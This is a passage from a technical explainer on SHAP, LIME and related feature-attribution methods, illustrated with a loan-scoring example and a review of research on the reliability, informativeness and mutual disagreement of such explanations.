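Here $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the attributions, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of single draws, and z is 1.96 for the usual 5% error level. The formula gives about 6,100 draws per feature for a difference of 1 point and about 610,000 for a difference of 0.1 points.

Goldwasser and Hooker use the formula to concentrate sampling on pairs of features that are hard to separate. They also tested ordinary estimates on German Credit, a public data set of 1,000 loan applicants. In more than a quarter of the cases they tried, they could not confirm the top feature at the 5% level. The ranking might still have been right in those cases, but the lender would have had no statistical basis for telling the applicant which feature mattered most.

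### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found a way to estimate all the attributions at once with a regression, which they called KernelSHAP. The software picks a number of subsets and estimates the value function for each by filling in the unknown features from the comparison group. It then fits a linear model to the results, with one yes-or-no input per feature that records whether the feature was known. The coefficients are the attributions, provided that each subset S of the n features gets the weight

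$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The empty subset and the full set have infinite weight, so the fitted model must exactly match the average score for the empty subset and the applicant's actual score for the full set.

The regression for the refused loan is small enough to do by hand. The fitted model must give 45 when neither feature is known and 30 when both are, so the two attributions must sum to −15. The value function is 20 when only the income is known, which suggests −25 for income, and 60 when only the record is known, which suggests +15 for the record. These sum to −10, which is 5 too high. Both subsets have the same weight, so the regression subtracts 2.5 from each figure, which gives −27.5 and +12.5, the exact SHAP values.

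KernelSHAP is exact for the interventional value function and the chosen comparison cases when it includes every subset of features. With many features, it has to leave most subsets out. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With 10 features, for example, a subset of one has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The software therefore includes all subsets of the most heavily weighted sizes where it can and samples from the rest. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) traces most of KernelSHAP's instability to this sampling and shows three runs on the same case, with identical settings, that produced different sets of four relevant features.

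Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs of the model than order sampling for similar accuracy. In tests against exact values, Boetius and colleagues found that a newer estimator, LeverageSHAP, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP. A provider can also estimate the remaining error. *SHAP@k* (2023) describes how to calculate confidence intervals from the variance of KernelSHAP's estimates. An applicant would learn more from an attribution of "−27.5, give or take 3" than from −27.5 alone.

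### TreeSHAP

Many lenders use large collections of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm for these models that does not need to sample subsets of features. Each leaf depends only on the few features tested on the path to it, so a single pass down the tree is enough to track the proportion of all subsets that would end up in each leaf. The running time is proportional to $TLD^2$, for T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps, however many features the lender has.

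The two versions of TreeSHAP use different value functions. The interventional version compares the applicant with one comparison case at a time. An input that mixes their feature values reaches a given leaf only if it takes the applicant's value wherever only the applicant would stay on the path, and the comparison case's value wherever only that case would. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that an existing formula gives the Shapley values for this all-or-nothing condition. Summing the results over leaves and trees, and averaging over comparison cases, gives exact interventional SHAP values.

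The original, path-dependent version needs no comparison cases. When a tree asks about an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. The result then depends on the order in which the tree asks its questions. Suppose the lender implements the original formula as a tree and that income and record agree for 90% of applicants, as in the earlier example of correlated features. The average score is now 49, and the refused applicant still scores 30. The tree can ask about income or the record first without changing anyone's score, but the attributions differ:

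| Method | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −29.5 | +10.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about income first | −33.5 | +14.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about the record first | −41.5 | +22.5 |
| Observational | −45.5 | +26.5 |

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that path-dependent values reflect the tree's structure as well as its outputs. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs a worse case than the lender's, in which two trees with identical predictions have path-dependent values of opposite signs for the same feature.

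The path-dependent version was meant to approximate observational SHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing observational SHAP exactly is #P-hard even for trees, so a fast exact algorithm is unlikely. Path-dependent attributions can also vary with how the lender arranged the splits inside a tree, which an applicant has no reason to care about. This is one more reason to prefer the interventional version.

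### How much the numbers change from run to run

For a fixed set of trees, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same attributions every time. *The best way to select features?* (2020) reports zero instability for a fixed forest, although the rankings change when developers retrain it. Other estimators' attributions vary even when the model stays the same.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often repeated runs of KernelSHAP disagree. They ran it five times for each person, with a new random sample of 100 comparison cases each time. On Give Me Some Credit, a credit data set with 10 features, two runs on the same neural network disagreed about the top feature 42.9% of the time. A better way of choosing the comparison cases reduced this to 32.0%. On German Credit and a diabetes data set, the same type of network had the same top feature in 96–97%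 of runs.

The attributions changed little, so most of the changes in rank probably came from features that were nearly tied. Hwang and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of new comparison cases from that of randomly chosen subsets. But their limit of 1,024 subsets covers every subset of the 10 features in Give Me Some Credit, so the new comparison cases are the more likely cause on that dataset.

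Hwang and colleagues summarised the comparison group with a few typical cases that stayed nearly the same in every run. The runs agreed with each other much better than runs using random samples did, but their attributions were three to eight times as far from those based on the full training data. A lender that checked only for consistency would therefore have preferred the less accurate method.

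Sampling noise can also be small compared with the effect of retraining. In an experiment on a neural network with 30 features, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that the order of 11% of feature pairs was unstable across KernelSHAP runs with 50 comparison cases, and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained versions of the network, the order of 87% of pairs was unstable.

### Imitating the model near one case

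Even exact SHAP values don't reproduce the value function. In the KernelSHAP calculation for the refused loan, the fitted model gives 17.5 instead of the true value of 20 when only the income is known, and 57.5 instead of 60 when only the record is known. More sampling can't remove these errors, because income and record interact and a sum of separate attributions has no term for an interaction.

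LIME, which Ribeiro and co-authors published in 2016, makes imitation the explicit goal. To explain one output, it generates many artificial cases around the real one, runs the model on all of them, and weights each by its closeness to the real case. It then fits a simple model g to the outputs of the complex model f by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\pi(z)$ is the weight of artificial case $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, usually by keeping the number of features small. The surrogate $g$ is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation.

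KernelSHAP solves the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. LIME gives the most weight to artificial cases that resemble the applicant, while KernelSHAP gives equal weight to subsets where almost all of the applicant's values are missing and subsets where almost all are present. KernelSHAP is therefore "local" only in that it explains one person's score. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by judgement, so its attributions may not add up to the model's output.

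The choice that matters most is how far from the case to sample. Take a model with one feature, f(x) = |x|, and a case at x = 0.5, where the model's slope is 1. Suppose LIME samples evenly within some distance of the case and weights all the samples equally:

| Sampling distance | Fitted slope | Surrogate's output at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.06 |

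Each line is the best possible fit to its own samples, and nothing in the model determines which distance is right. The wider neighbourhoods include negative values of x, where the model slopes the other way. This pulls the fitted slope towards zero and moves the line away from the model's output of 0.5 at the case it is supposed to explain.

A surrogate is usually judged by its local fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the model's on cases near the one in question. This is often measured as an average squared error. With a sampling distance of 0.5, local fidelity is perfect because the line and the model agree everywhere between 0 and 1. But at x = −1, the line gives −1 and the model gives 1, because the model bends at zero. Samples between 0 and 1 cannot reveal that bend.

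A surrogate that matches a lender's model for everyone with debts similar to the applicant's can still badly mispredict what the model would decide if the applicant paid off all of them. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee that the explanation holds within a region around the case. An applicant considering a large change would need to know how far that region extends.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

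Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019) that organisations should avoid this problem instead of trying to manage it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a full substitute for it. If people could read the explanation, the organisation could use it to make the decisions and discard the black box.
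2. An explanation that is simpler than what the model computes must therefore be wrong in some cases.
3. The person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.
4. When the data are tables of meaningful features, interpretable models often predict about as well as black boxes.
5. So for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models.

The second premise fits LIME better than SHAP. A LIME surrogate predicts outputs, and some of its predictions are false. Exact SHAP values of −27.5 and +12.5 don't predict the output for any other case, and they correctly divide up the 15-point difference between the applicant's score and the average. The fair complaint is that they omit information, such as the interaction between income and record. That omission can mislead an applicant, but it isn't an error in the same sense as a false prediction.

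One reply is that a simplification can be false and still help people understand. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) compares explanation models to the idealised models that scientists use. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. This is a good answer to the claim that an inaccurate explanation is worthless. But physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate (at high pressure, for instance), whereas an applicant who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where it does.

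The recommendation depends mostly on the fourth premise. If an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box, even a fairly good explanation of the black box is a poor substitute for a model people can read. Vidal and Ferry support the premise with the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the common situation in which many different models predict almost equally well. Some of those models may well be simple. The best simple model can also be very hard to compute, but Vidal and Ferry report that solvers now handle some versions of the problem with thousands of features. The developer also has to find the model only once, while SHAP needs a new calculation for every applicant.

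Recent evidence on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, an applicant would still need a while to read an additive model with 50 curves.

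Some evidence, however, favors less readable models. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial data sets. It predicted better than boosted trees and other standard methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. If that advantage holds for credit data, a lender that insists on a readable model will refuse some people who would have repaid. For images and free text, a short points table is rarely a serious alternative because the inputs are pixels and words. Vidal and Ferry accept that post hoc explanation is important where transparency by design isn't feasible.

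A lender can test whether the fourth premise holds in its own case by training both kinds of model on its own data and comparing their errors. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

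## What an attribution does and does not reveal about the model

Even if a lender's attributions are exact and it discloses its comparison group, people tend to read more into them than the arithmetic supports. They take a positive attribution to mean that more of the feature would raise the score, or a zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. Researchers do this too. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and co-authors concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite that conclusion in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* as an example of an inference that such values can't support.

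### Different models with the same attribution

Their result covers every attribution method that is both "complete" and "linear". "Complete" means the same as "efficient". A method is linear if, in an additive model, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its own curve were the whole model. Interventional SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

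A model with one feature is enough to show the problem, because completeness then fixes the attribution as the output minus the average output. Suppose a lender scores people only on income, incomes range evenly from 0 to 100 (in thousands of dollars), and an applicant earns 40. Here are two models the lender might be using:

- Model A: the score equals the income.
- Model B: the score is 50 for incomes up to 30, falls steadily to 30 at an income of 50, then climbs steadily to 78 at an income of 100.

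Both models give this applicant a score of 40 and have an average score of 50, so the attribution is −10 in both cases. If the applicant's income rose to 50, the score would rise by 10 points under model A and fall by 10 under model B, and the attribution alone does not show which would happen.

The general proof works the same way. One can choose any behaviour for the model near the case, then bend the model further away from it until the average gives any desired attribution. One straight segment with the right slope is enough. The proof assumes that some of the comparison group lies outside the neighbourhood of the case, since otherwise there would be nowhere to bend the model. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that follow the chosen behaviour nearby and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, are made of straight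 pieces, so they meet this second assumption once they are moderately large. The proof is for continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete ones with more than a few values. It doesn't cover the lender's original formula, in which income is only high or low.

They state the theorem in the language of medical testing. Someone looks at an attribution and judges whether the model is rising or falling near the case. Specificity is the probability of correctly judging a rising model to be rising, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly judging a falling model to be falling. Both are worst cases over all the models in question. For any way of reading the attribution,

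$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No way of interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between sensitivity and specificity than a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 on both, or always answering "falling", which achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The plain gradient, which is linear but not complete, reliably shows whether the output responds to very small changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to show this because they also depend on how the model behaves far from the input, at the comparison cases.

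### Do typical models behave like the worst case?

Even if no lender would use model B, the attribution does not show the applicant the direction of income's effect. A lender could rule out model B by guaranteeing that its score never falls as income rises, but the applicant would then learn the direction from the guarantee.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages instead of worst cases. They take simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and find that at x = 1 the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. However, the proof requires a comparison group whose average is zero, and the proposition as stated omits this condition. Without it, the result can be badly wrong. If n = 2 and every comparison case is 0.9, which the stated conditions allow, the signs disagree for less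 than 1% of the models.

Their experiments used five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. For each, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test cases per network. To find out how each network behaved, they made 20 copies of a case and changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it for the recourse task, and whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of other features for the spurious-feature task.

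SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. Varying the neighbourhood size from 1% to 50% of the range made little difference.

However, the recourse test has a weakness. It predicted that raising a feature would help if the feature's attribution was above some cut-off. In a linear model, the attribution is the weight times the distance from the average, so anyone below the average gets a negative attribution for a feature that would help if raised. In the version of the lender's formula without the joint term, the low income has an attribution of −20, but a higher income would still add 40 points. The test would therefore do about as badly on a linear model with evenly spread features, even though dividing the attribution by the distance from the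 average gives the exact weight. This could also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average, since no value lies below the minimum.

The recourse experiment is good evidence against treating the sign of an attribution as advice, which Bilodeau and colleagues point out some published work does. It is weaker evidence that the attributions contain nothing useful. SHAP also did poorly on the spurious-feature test, which used only the size of the attribution and so isn't affected by the problem with signs.

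### Running the model instead

One can find out what the model would do with a changed input by changing the input and running the model. For the refused applicant in the original example, a single run with a high income gives 90, a 60-point gain that nobody could have inferred from the attribution of −27.5.

A few runs could miss a narrow spike in the output when features are continuous. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random runs are still reliable if the output can't change faster than some known rate. Such runs never flag a feature that has no effect, and the chance of missing a real effect shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. In the paper's example, ten features (say, ten pixels of a watermark) each move by up to 5%, and the tester wants to catch any change of more than 1% in the output. About 20,000 runs catch such a change over 90% of the time. A dozen runs would be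 enough for one feature, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

Twenty thousand runs is fewer than the roughly 50,000 combinations used for each SHAP explanation of the tabular data in the same experiments, which averaged over 500 subsets and 100 comparison cases. Two other obstacles are more serious. The guarantee doesn't apply to a model built from decision trees, because its output can jump suddenly, although a developer can check each interval between the trees' splits. Applicants also can't run the lender's model themselves, so they have to ask the lender a specific question and trust the answer.

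### How much an explanation narrows down the model

Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be, without fixing a specific question in advance. They start with the set of models the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The applicant's score eliminates every model that would have given a different score. The explanation then eliminates every remaining model that would have had a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex.

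Their measure of complexity is the Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Pick n random cases, give each a random label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and see how closely the best model in the set $\mathcal{F}$ can match the labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \bigl(\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

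If the models still consistent with the explanation can match any labels for other cases as well as before, the recipient has learned nothing from it about how the model treats those cases.

An attribution can rule out some models and still reveal little about the one that made the decision. A decision tree's output, for example, is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero for some applicant rules out only the trees with a split exactly at that applicant's values, so the recipient still has no idea what the tree looks like.

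SHAP can reveal more, because it averages the model's outputs over much of the input space. But for ten features it provides only ten equations for 1,023 unknown averages, one for each non-empty set of features to average over. Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP values are never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the overall average, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, randomly chosen cases almost never do. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each random case and give it any label without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

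More surprisingly, the same is true of additive models whose curves are deep trees. SHAP correctly recovers each curve's height at the applicant's value, relative to the curve's average, but that one point does not determine the rest of the curve.

For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative. A tree with K levels has at most $2^K$ leaves. If it uses all of them to match random labels, it has none left to adjust its average output, which the SHAP values determine. This result is reassuring for a tree with three levels and eight leaves, but much less so for a typical lender's model. One could rewrite a sum of 1,000 trees of depth 6 as a single tree of depth 6,000 at most, so the result technically applies, but the proof would then require at least $2^{6000}$ random cases. The definition only classifies an explanation as informative or not, and Günther and colleagues name measuring the amount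 of information as the next step.

They go too far in concluding that, without some guarantee about the model or the explanation, one can't deduce any "tangible information" from current methods. A score of 30 with attributions of −27.5 and +12.5 implies an average score of 45, whatever the model is. An applicant could well want to know that, even though it doesn't help predict the model's output for anyone else.

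Günther and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument, that a local explanation should only account for one decision and was never meant to help anyone reconstruct the model. They answer that SHAP probes the model's behaviour on many other inputs, so its values must limit how the model could behave on those inputs. This answer is convincing for applicants who want to know what would have changed their score, since that depends on how the model treats a different input. It matters less to an insurer who only wants to attribute the difference between one premium and the average to individual features.

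A provider can make an attribution more informative in two ways. It can disclose that the model is simple, for example by stating the maximum depth of its tree. Or it can guarantee that the explanation is locally stable, which means that within a stated distance r of the case, the explanations for any two inputs differ by at most δ times the distance between them. Suppose the gradient at an income of $40,000 is 1 point per $1,000, and the lender guarantees that the gradient changes by no more than 0.02 for each $1,000 change in income between $30,000 and $50,000. An extra $10,000 must then add between 9 and 11 points, which is information an applicant could use. Günther and colleagues prove that such guarantees make gradients informative for all smooth models with bounded slopes, but they have no matching proof for SHAP.

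### A feature that fixes the output and gets zero

Everything so far has been about what an attribution reveals about other inputs. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé argue that exact SHAP values can mislead people about the very output they explain. Their simplest example, in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability:

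| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, SHAP gives all the credit to feature 2, even though feature 1 alone determines the output. Whenever feature 1 is 1, as it is here, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. The average output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 5/4 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Feature 1 adds 1/4 if it comes first and subtracts 1/4 if it comes second, so its attribution is zero. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 1/4.

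The group defines "no bearing" precisely using two kinds of logic-based explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes them as answers to "why?" and "why not something else?" An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output, so that removing any one of them breaks the guarantee. In the example, it can be written as the rule "if feature 1 is 1, then the output is 1." A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that could change the output if they took other values. Both explanations in the example consist of feature 1 alone. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

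These definitions work well for the refused loan. At a threshold of 50, a low income guarantees refusal and only a change in income can reverse it, so income is relevant to the decision and the repayment record isn't. SHAP gives the record +12.5 when applied to the score but zero when applied to the decision, so here it agrees with the definitions when both explain the decision.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) examines whether the two-feature model is an isolated case. If the first two outputs are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, the attributions are 0 and α, so the misplaced credit can be arbitrarily large. (The table above has α = 1/4.) The paper also constructs yes-or-no classifiers, with any number of features from four up, in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest attribution. Other examples have outputs that change smoothly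 and at a limited rate, so restricting attention to smooth models doesn't solve the problem. Despite the word "pervasively" in its title, the paper doesn't show how often the problem occurs in models trained on real data.

### Corrected scores and what they cost

The group's remedy keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output as the value function. The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, the output becomes guaranteed when feature 1 is fixed, whichever feature comes first, so feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. A feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and the method also works when the outputs are categories without numerical values.

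Unlike SHAP values, these corrected scores have no sign and are not measured in points, so they can't show whether a feature helped or hurt, or by how much. They also depend heavily on which outputs count as the same. If only a score of exactly 30 counts as the same as the refused applicant's, both features are necessary, and income and record get one half each. If the lender counts any score within 20 points as the same, a low income alone is enough to guarantee the same output, because all low-income applicants score 10 or 30. Income then gets 1 and the record gets 0.

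The scores are also difficult to compute, and Létoffé and colleagues know of no exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Their tool, nuSHAP, samples random orders of the features, much like the simplest SHAP estimator. At each step it must check whether a set of features guarantees the output. This check is fast for some simple kinds of classifier but not for complex models, where nuSHAP tests the guarantee only on a sample of cases. On a census data set, nuSHAP took 1.9 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 3.4. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281.

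The shortcut gives up much of the rigour that motivated the method, because a guarantee that holds across a sample may fail for the next applicant. Continuous features create a further problem. If nobody else in the sample has exactly the applicant's income, no sampled case with that income has a different outcome, so income alone counts as a guarantee. The same is true of any other feature with a unique value. Observational SHAP has a similar problem when every value in the data is unique. Grouping similar values would help, but it would require another choice about how to code features.

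Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from both tools on 11 data sets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small iris data set and about 0.7 for another decision tree, but below 0.1 for one set of boosted trees and zero for the digit images. The two measures can therefore differ widely in practice, particularly for complex models. The comparison can't show which is the better explanation.

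### Average contribution or guarantee?

A defender of SHAP can reply that it was meant to measure how much, on average, a feature moves the expected output as the features become known in random order, and was never meant to measure guarantees. In the two-feature example, learning only that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4.

Huang and Marques-Silva say in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that they can't see any meaning the attributions could have that wouldn't mislead a human decision-maker. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also quotes an assurance from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who advocate the method, that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero.

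Shapley's null-player property applies to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Feature 2 adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, so the counterexample doesn't contradict the property. But an ordinary reader of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sentence would take it to be about this prediction, which feature 2 can't affect as long as feature 1 stays at 1. The example therefore refutes the plain-language summary of the property, which is the version applicants see.

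In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) offer a sensible way through such disputes by distinguishing several senses in which a feature might not matter. It might be unrelated to the outcome in the data, or add no information beyond what the other features provide. Removing it might not worsen predictions. The model might ignore it everywhere, or only near one case. Changing it might have no effect in the real world. They treat these as separate questions and warn against replacing one method with another unless both address the same question. By that standard, the corrected scores answer a different question from SHAP more than they correct it, although that question is the better one for many refused applicants.

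The misleading zero is also easier for a developer to detect. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds a cosine of one feature to a sine of another. The cosine passes through zero, so the first feature's attribution is zero at some values, even though the model clearly depends on it. A developer can judge a feature's overall importance by how its attribution varies across all cases. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets −1/2, 0, +1/2 and 0 in the four rows, so a developer who computes all four can see that the model uses it. A person who receives only the explanation for the last row can't tell this from the zero.

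Even zeros for every real case aren't proof that a model ignores a feature. Suppose again that income and repayment record always agree, with both types of applicant equally common, and that the model's scores are:

| Income | Record | Score | Do such applicants exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blemished | 0 | Yes |
| High | Clean | 60 | Yes |
| Low | Clean | 80 | No |
| High | Blemished | 20 | No |

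For an applicant with a high income and a clean record, interventional SHAP gives income an attribution of zero, because income raises the expected score from 30 to 40 if it comes first and lowers it from 70 to 60 if it comes second. Income also gets zero for the other existing type of applicant. Yet the model does use income, since a low-income applicant with a clean record, a type not yet in the data, would get a different score. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a more troubling case, in which the output depends on a feature even among the real cases, but SHAP still gives that feature zero for all of them.

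Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a way to fix this problem. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the features could take separately, including combinations that never occur together, then the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations. The converse is also true. In practice, the developer shuffles each column independently before computing the attributions. In the example above, income then gets +5 or −5 for every type of applicant. They also prove a similar result for attributions that are small on average instead of exactly zero. That result applies directly to KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the true SHAP values. This is one of the few inferences from SHAP that requires no assumption about the type of model.

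### Which conclusions hold for which models

How much follows from exact interventional SHAP values depends mostly on what the recipient already knows about the model:

| Known about the model | What the attributions then establish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The average score, given the person's own score. A non-zero attribution means that the model uses the feature somewhere. Zeros throughout the shuffled data mean that it doesn't. |
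| Linear | The weight of every feature on which the person differs from the average, and so the effect of any change in those features. |
| Additive, with curves of any shape | The height of each curve at the person's value, relative to its average. The effect of moving to another value follows only with the explanation of someone who has that value. |
| A single shallow tree | Some restriction on which trees are possible, but no simple rule for reading off the effect of a change. |
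| A large neural network or deep trees | Nothing certain about the size or direction of the effect of a change. |

In an additive model, the difference between two people's attributions for a feature is exactly what one of them would gain by having the other's value. This isn't true of the lender's original formula, because it has a joint term. The income attributions of the two applicants with clean records differ by 55 points, but having the higher income raises the score by 60. An applicant therefore needs to know that the model is additive before relying on this calculation, and the attributions for a single case can't show that.

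## How reliable attributions have proved in tests

The lender's formula is short enough that anyone can check an attribution by hand. For a neural network with hundreds of features, there is usually no correct list of the features that mattered, so testers have nothing to check the attributions against. They can compare estimated SHAP values with exact ones, but that measures only sampling error, not whether the features at the top of the list led to a refusal.

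Testers have to use substitutes, and all of them have weaknesses:

| Test | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted feature | Train a model to rely on a known signal and see whether the attributions pick it out | Planted signals tend to be cruder than those a model picks up by itself |
| Synthetic data | Generate outcomes from a known rule and compare the attributions with the rule | The model may have learned a different rule |
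| Removal | Change the top-ranked features and measure how far the output moves | The altered cases may look like nothing in the training data |
| Agreement | Compare several methods on the same output | Methods can share an error or answer different questions |
| Stability | Change the input slightly and see how much the attributions change | A method that gave everyone the same attributions would pass |

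One kind of removal test avoids unfamiliar inputs by deleting the top-ranked features from the data and training a new model without them. But the new model isn't the one that made the decision. If income and savings carry the same information, a model trained without income can use savings and predict just as well, even if the original relied entirely on income. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) add in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who need an explanation often have no access to the model, so they can't retrain it.

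### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees didn't mind if the scores differed, but expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs.

The team then applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) to a range of models. One data set was COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches of the image.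 Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when both scored single pixels.

Some of the agreement measures are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. For COMPAS, one measure was the share of features that two top-five lists had in common. With only seven features to choose from, two random lists of five would have 71% of their features in common on average.

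It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is error. Take the lender's formula without the joint term, 10 + 40I + 20R, and the applicant with a low income and a clean record:

| Method | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +40 | +20 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | +20 |
| SHAP | −20 | +10 |

The three methods give income different signs and rank different features first, yet all three are correct. The gradient is the number of points a higher value would add. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives zero for a low income because the lender codes low income as 0. SHAP compares the applicant with the average.

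The COMPAS results fit this explanation. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients, which both multiply a slope by a distance. The two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. How often methods disagree is therefore a poor estimate of how often they are wrong, but disagreement still matters to people who don't know what each method measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to "don't know".

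*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could spare developers some confusion, but it would make agreement useless as a test of whether the explanations are accurate, because the model would have been trained to produce it.

### Do the attributions depend on the model at all?

An explanation of a model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based two tests on this idea for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the highlighted images before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network to memorise them. This network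 fits more than 95% of its training examples but does no better than guessing on new ones.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same image no matter how many layers were randomized. Its output looked much like that of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the ranking of the signed attributions lost all correlation with the original almost immediately, a change that a person looking at the picture would probably have missed.

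*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a map that traces the object looks plausible for almost any network. Its test pictures therefore combine several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed.

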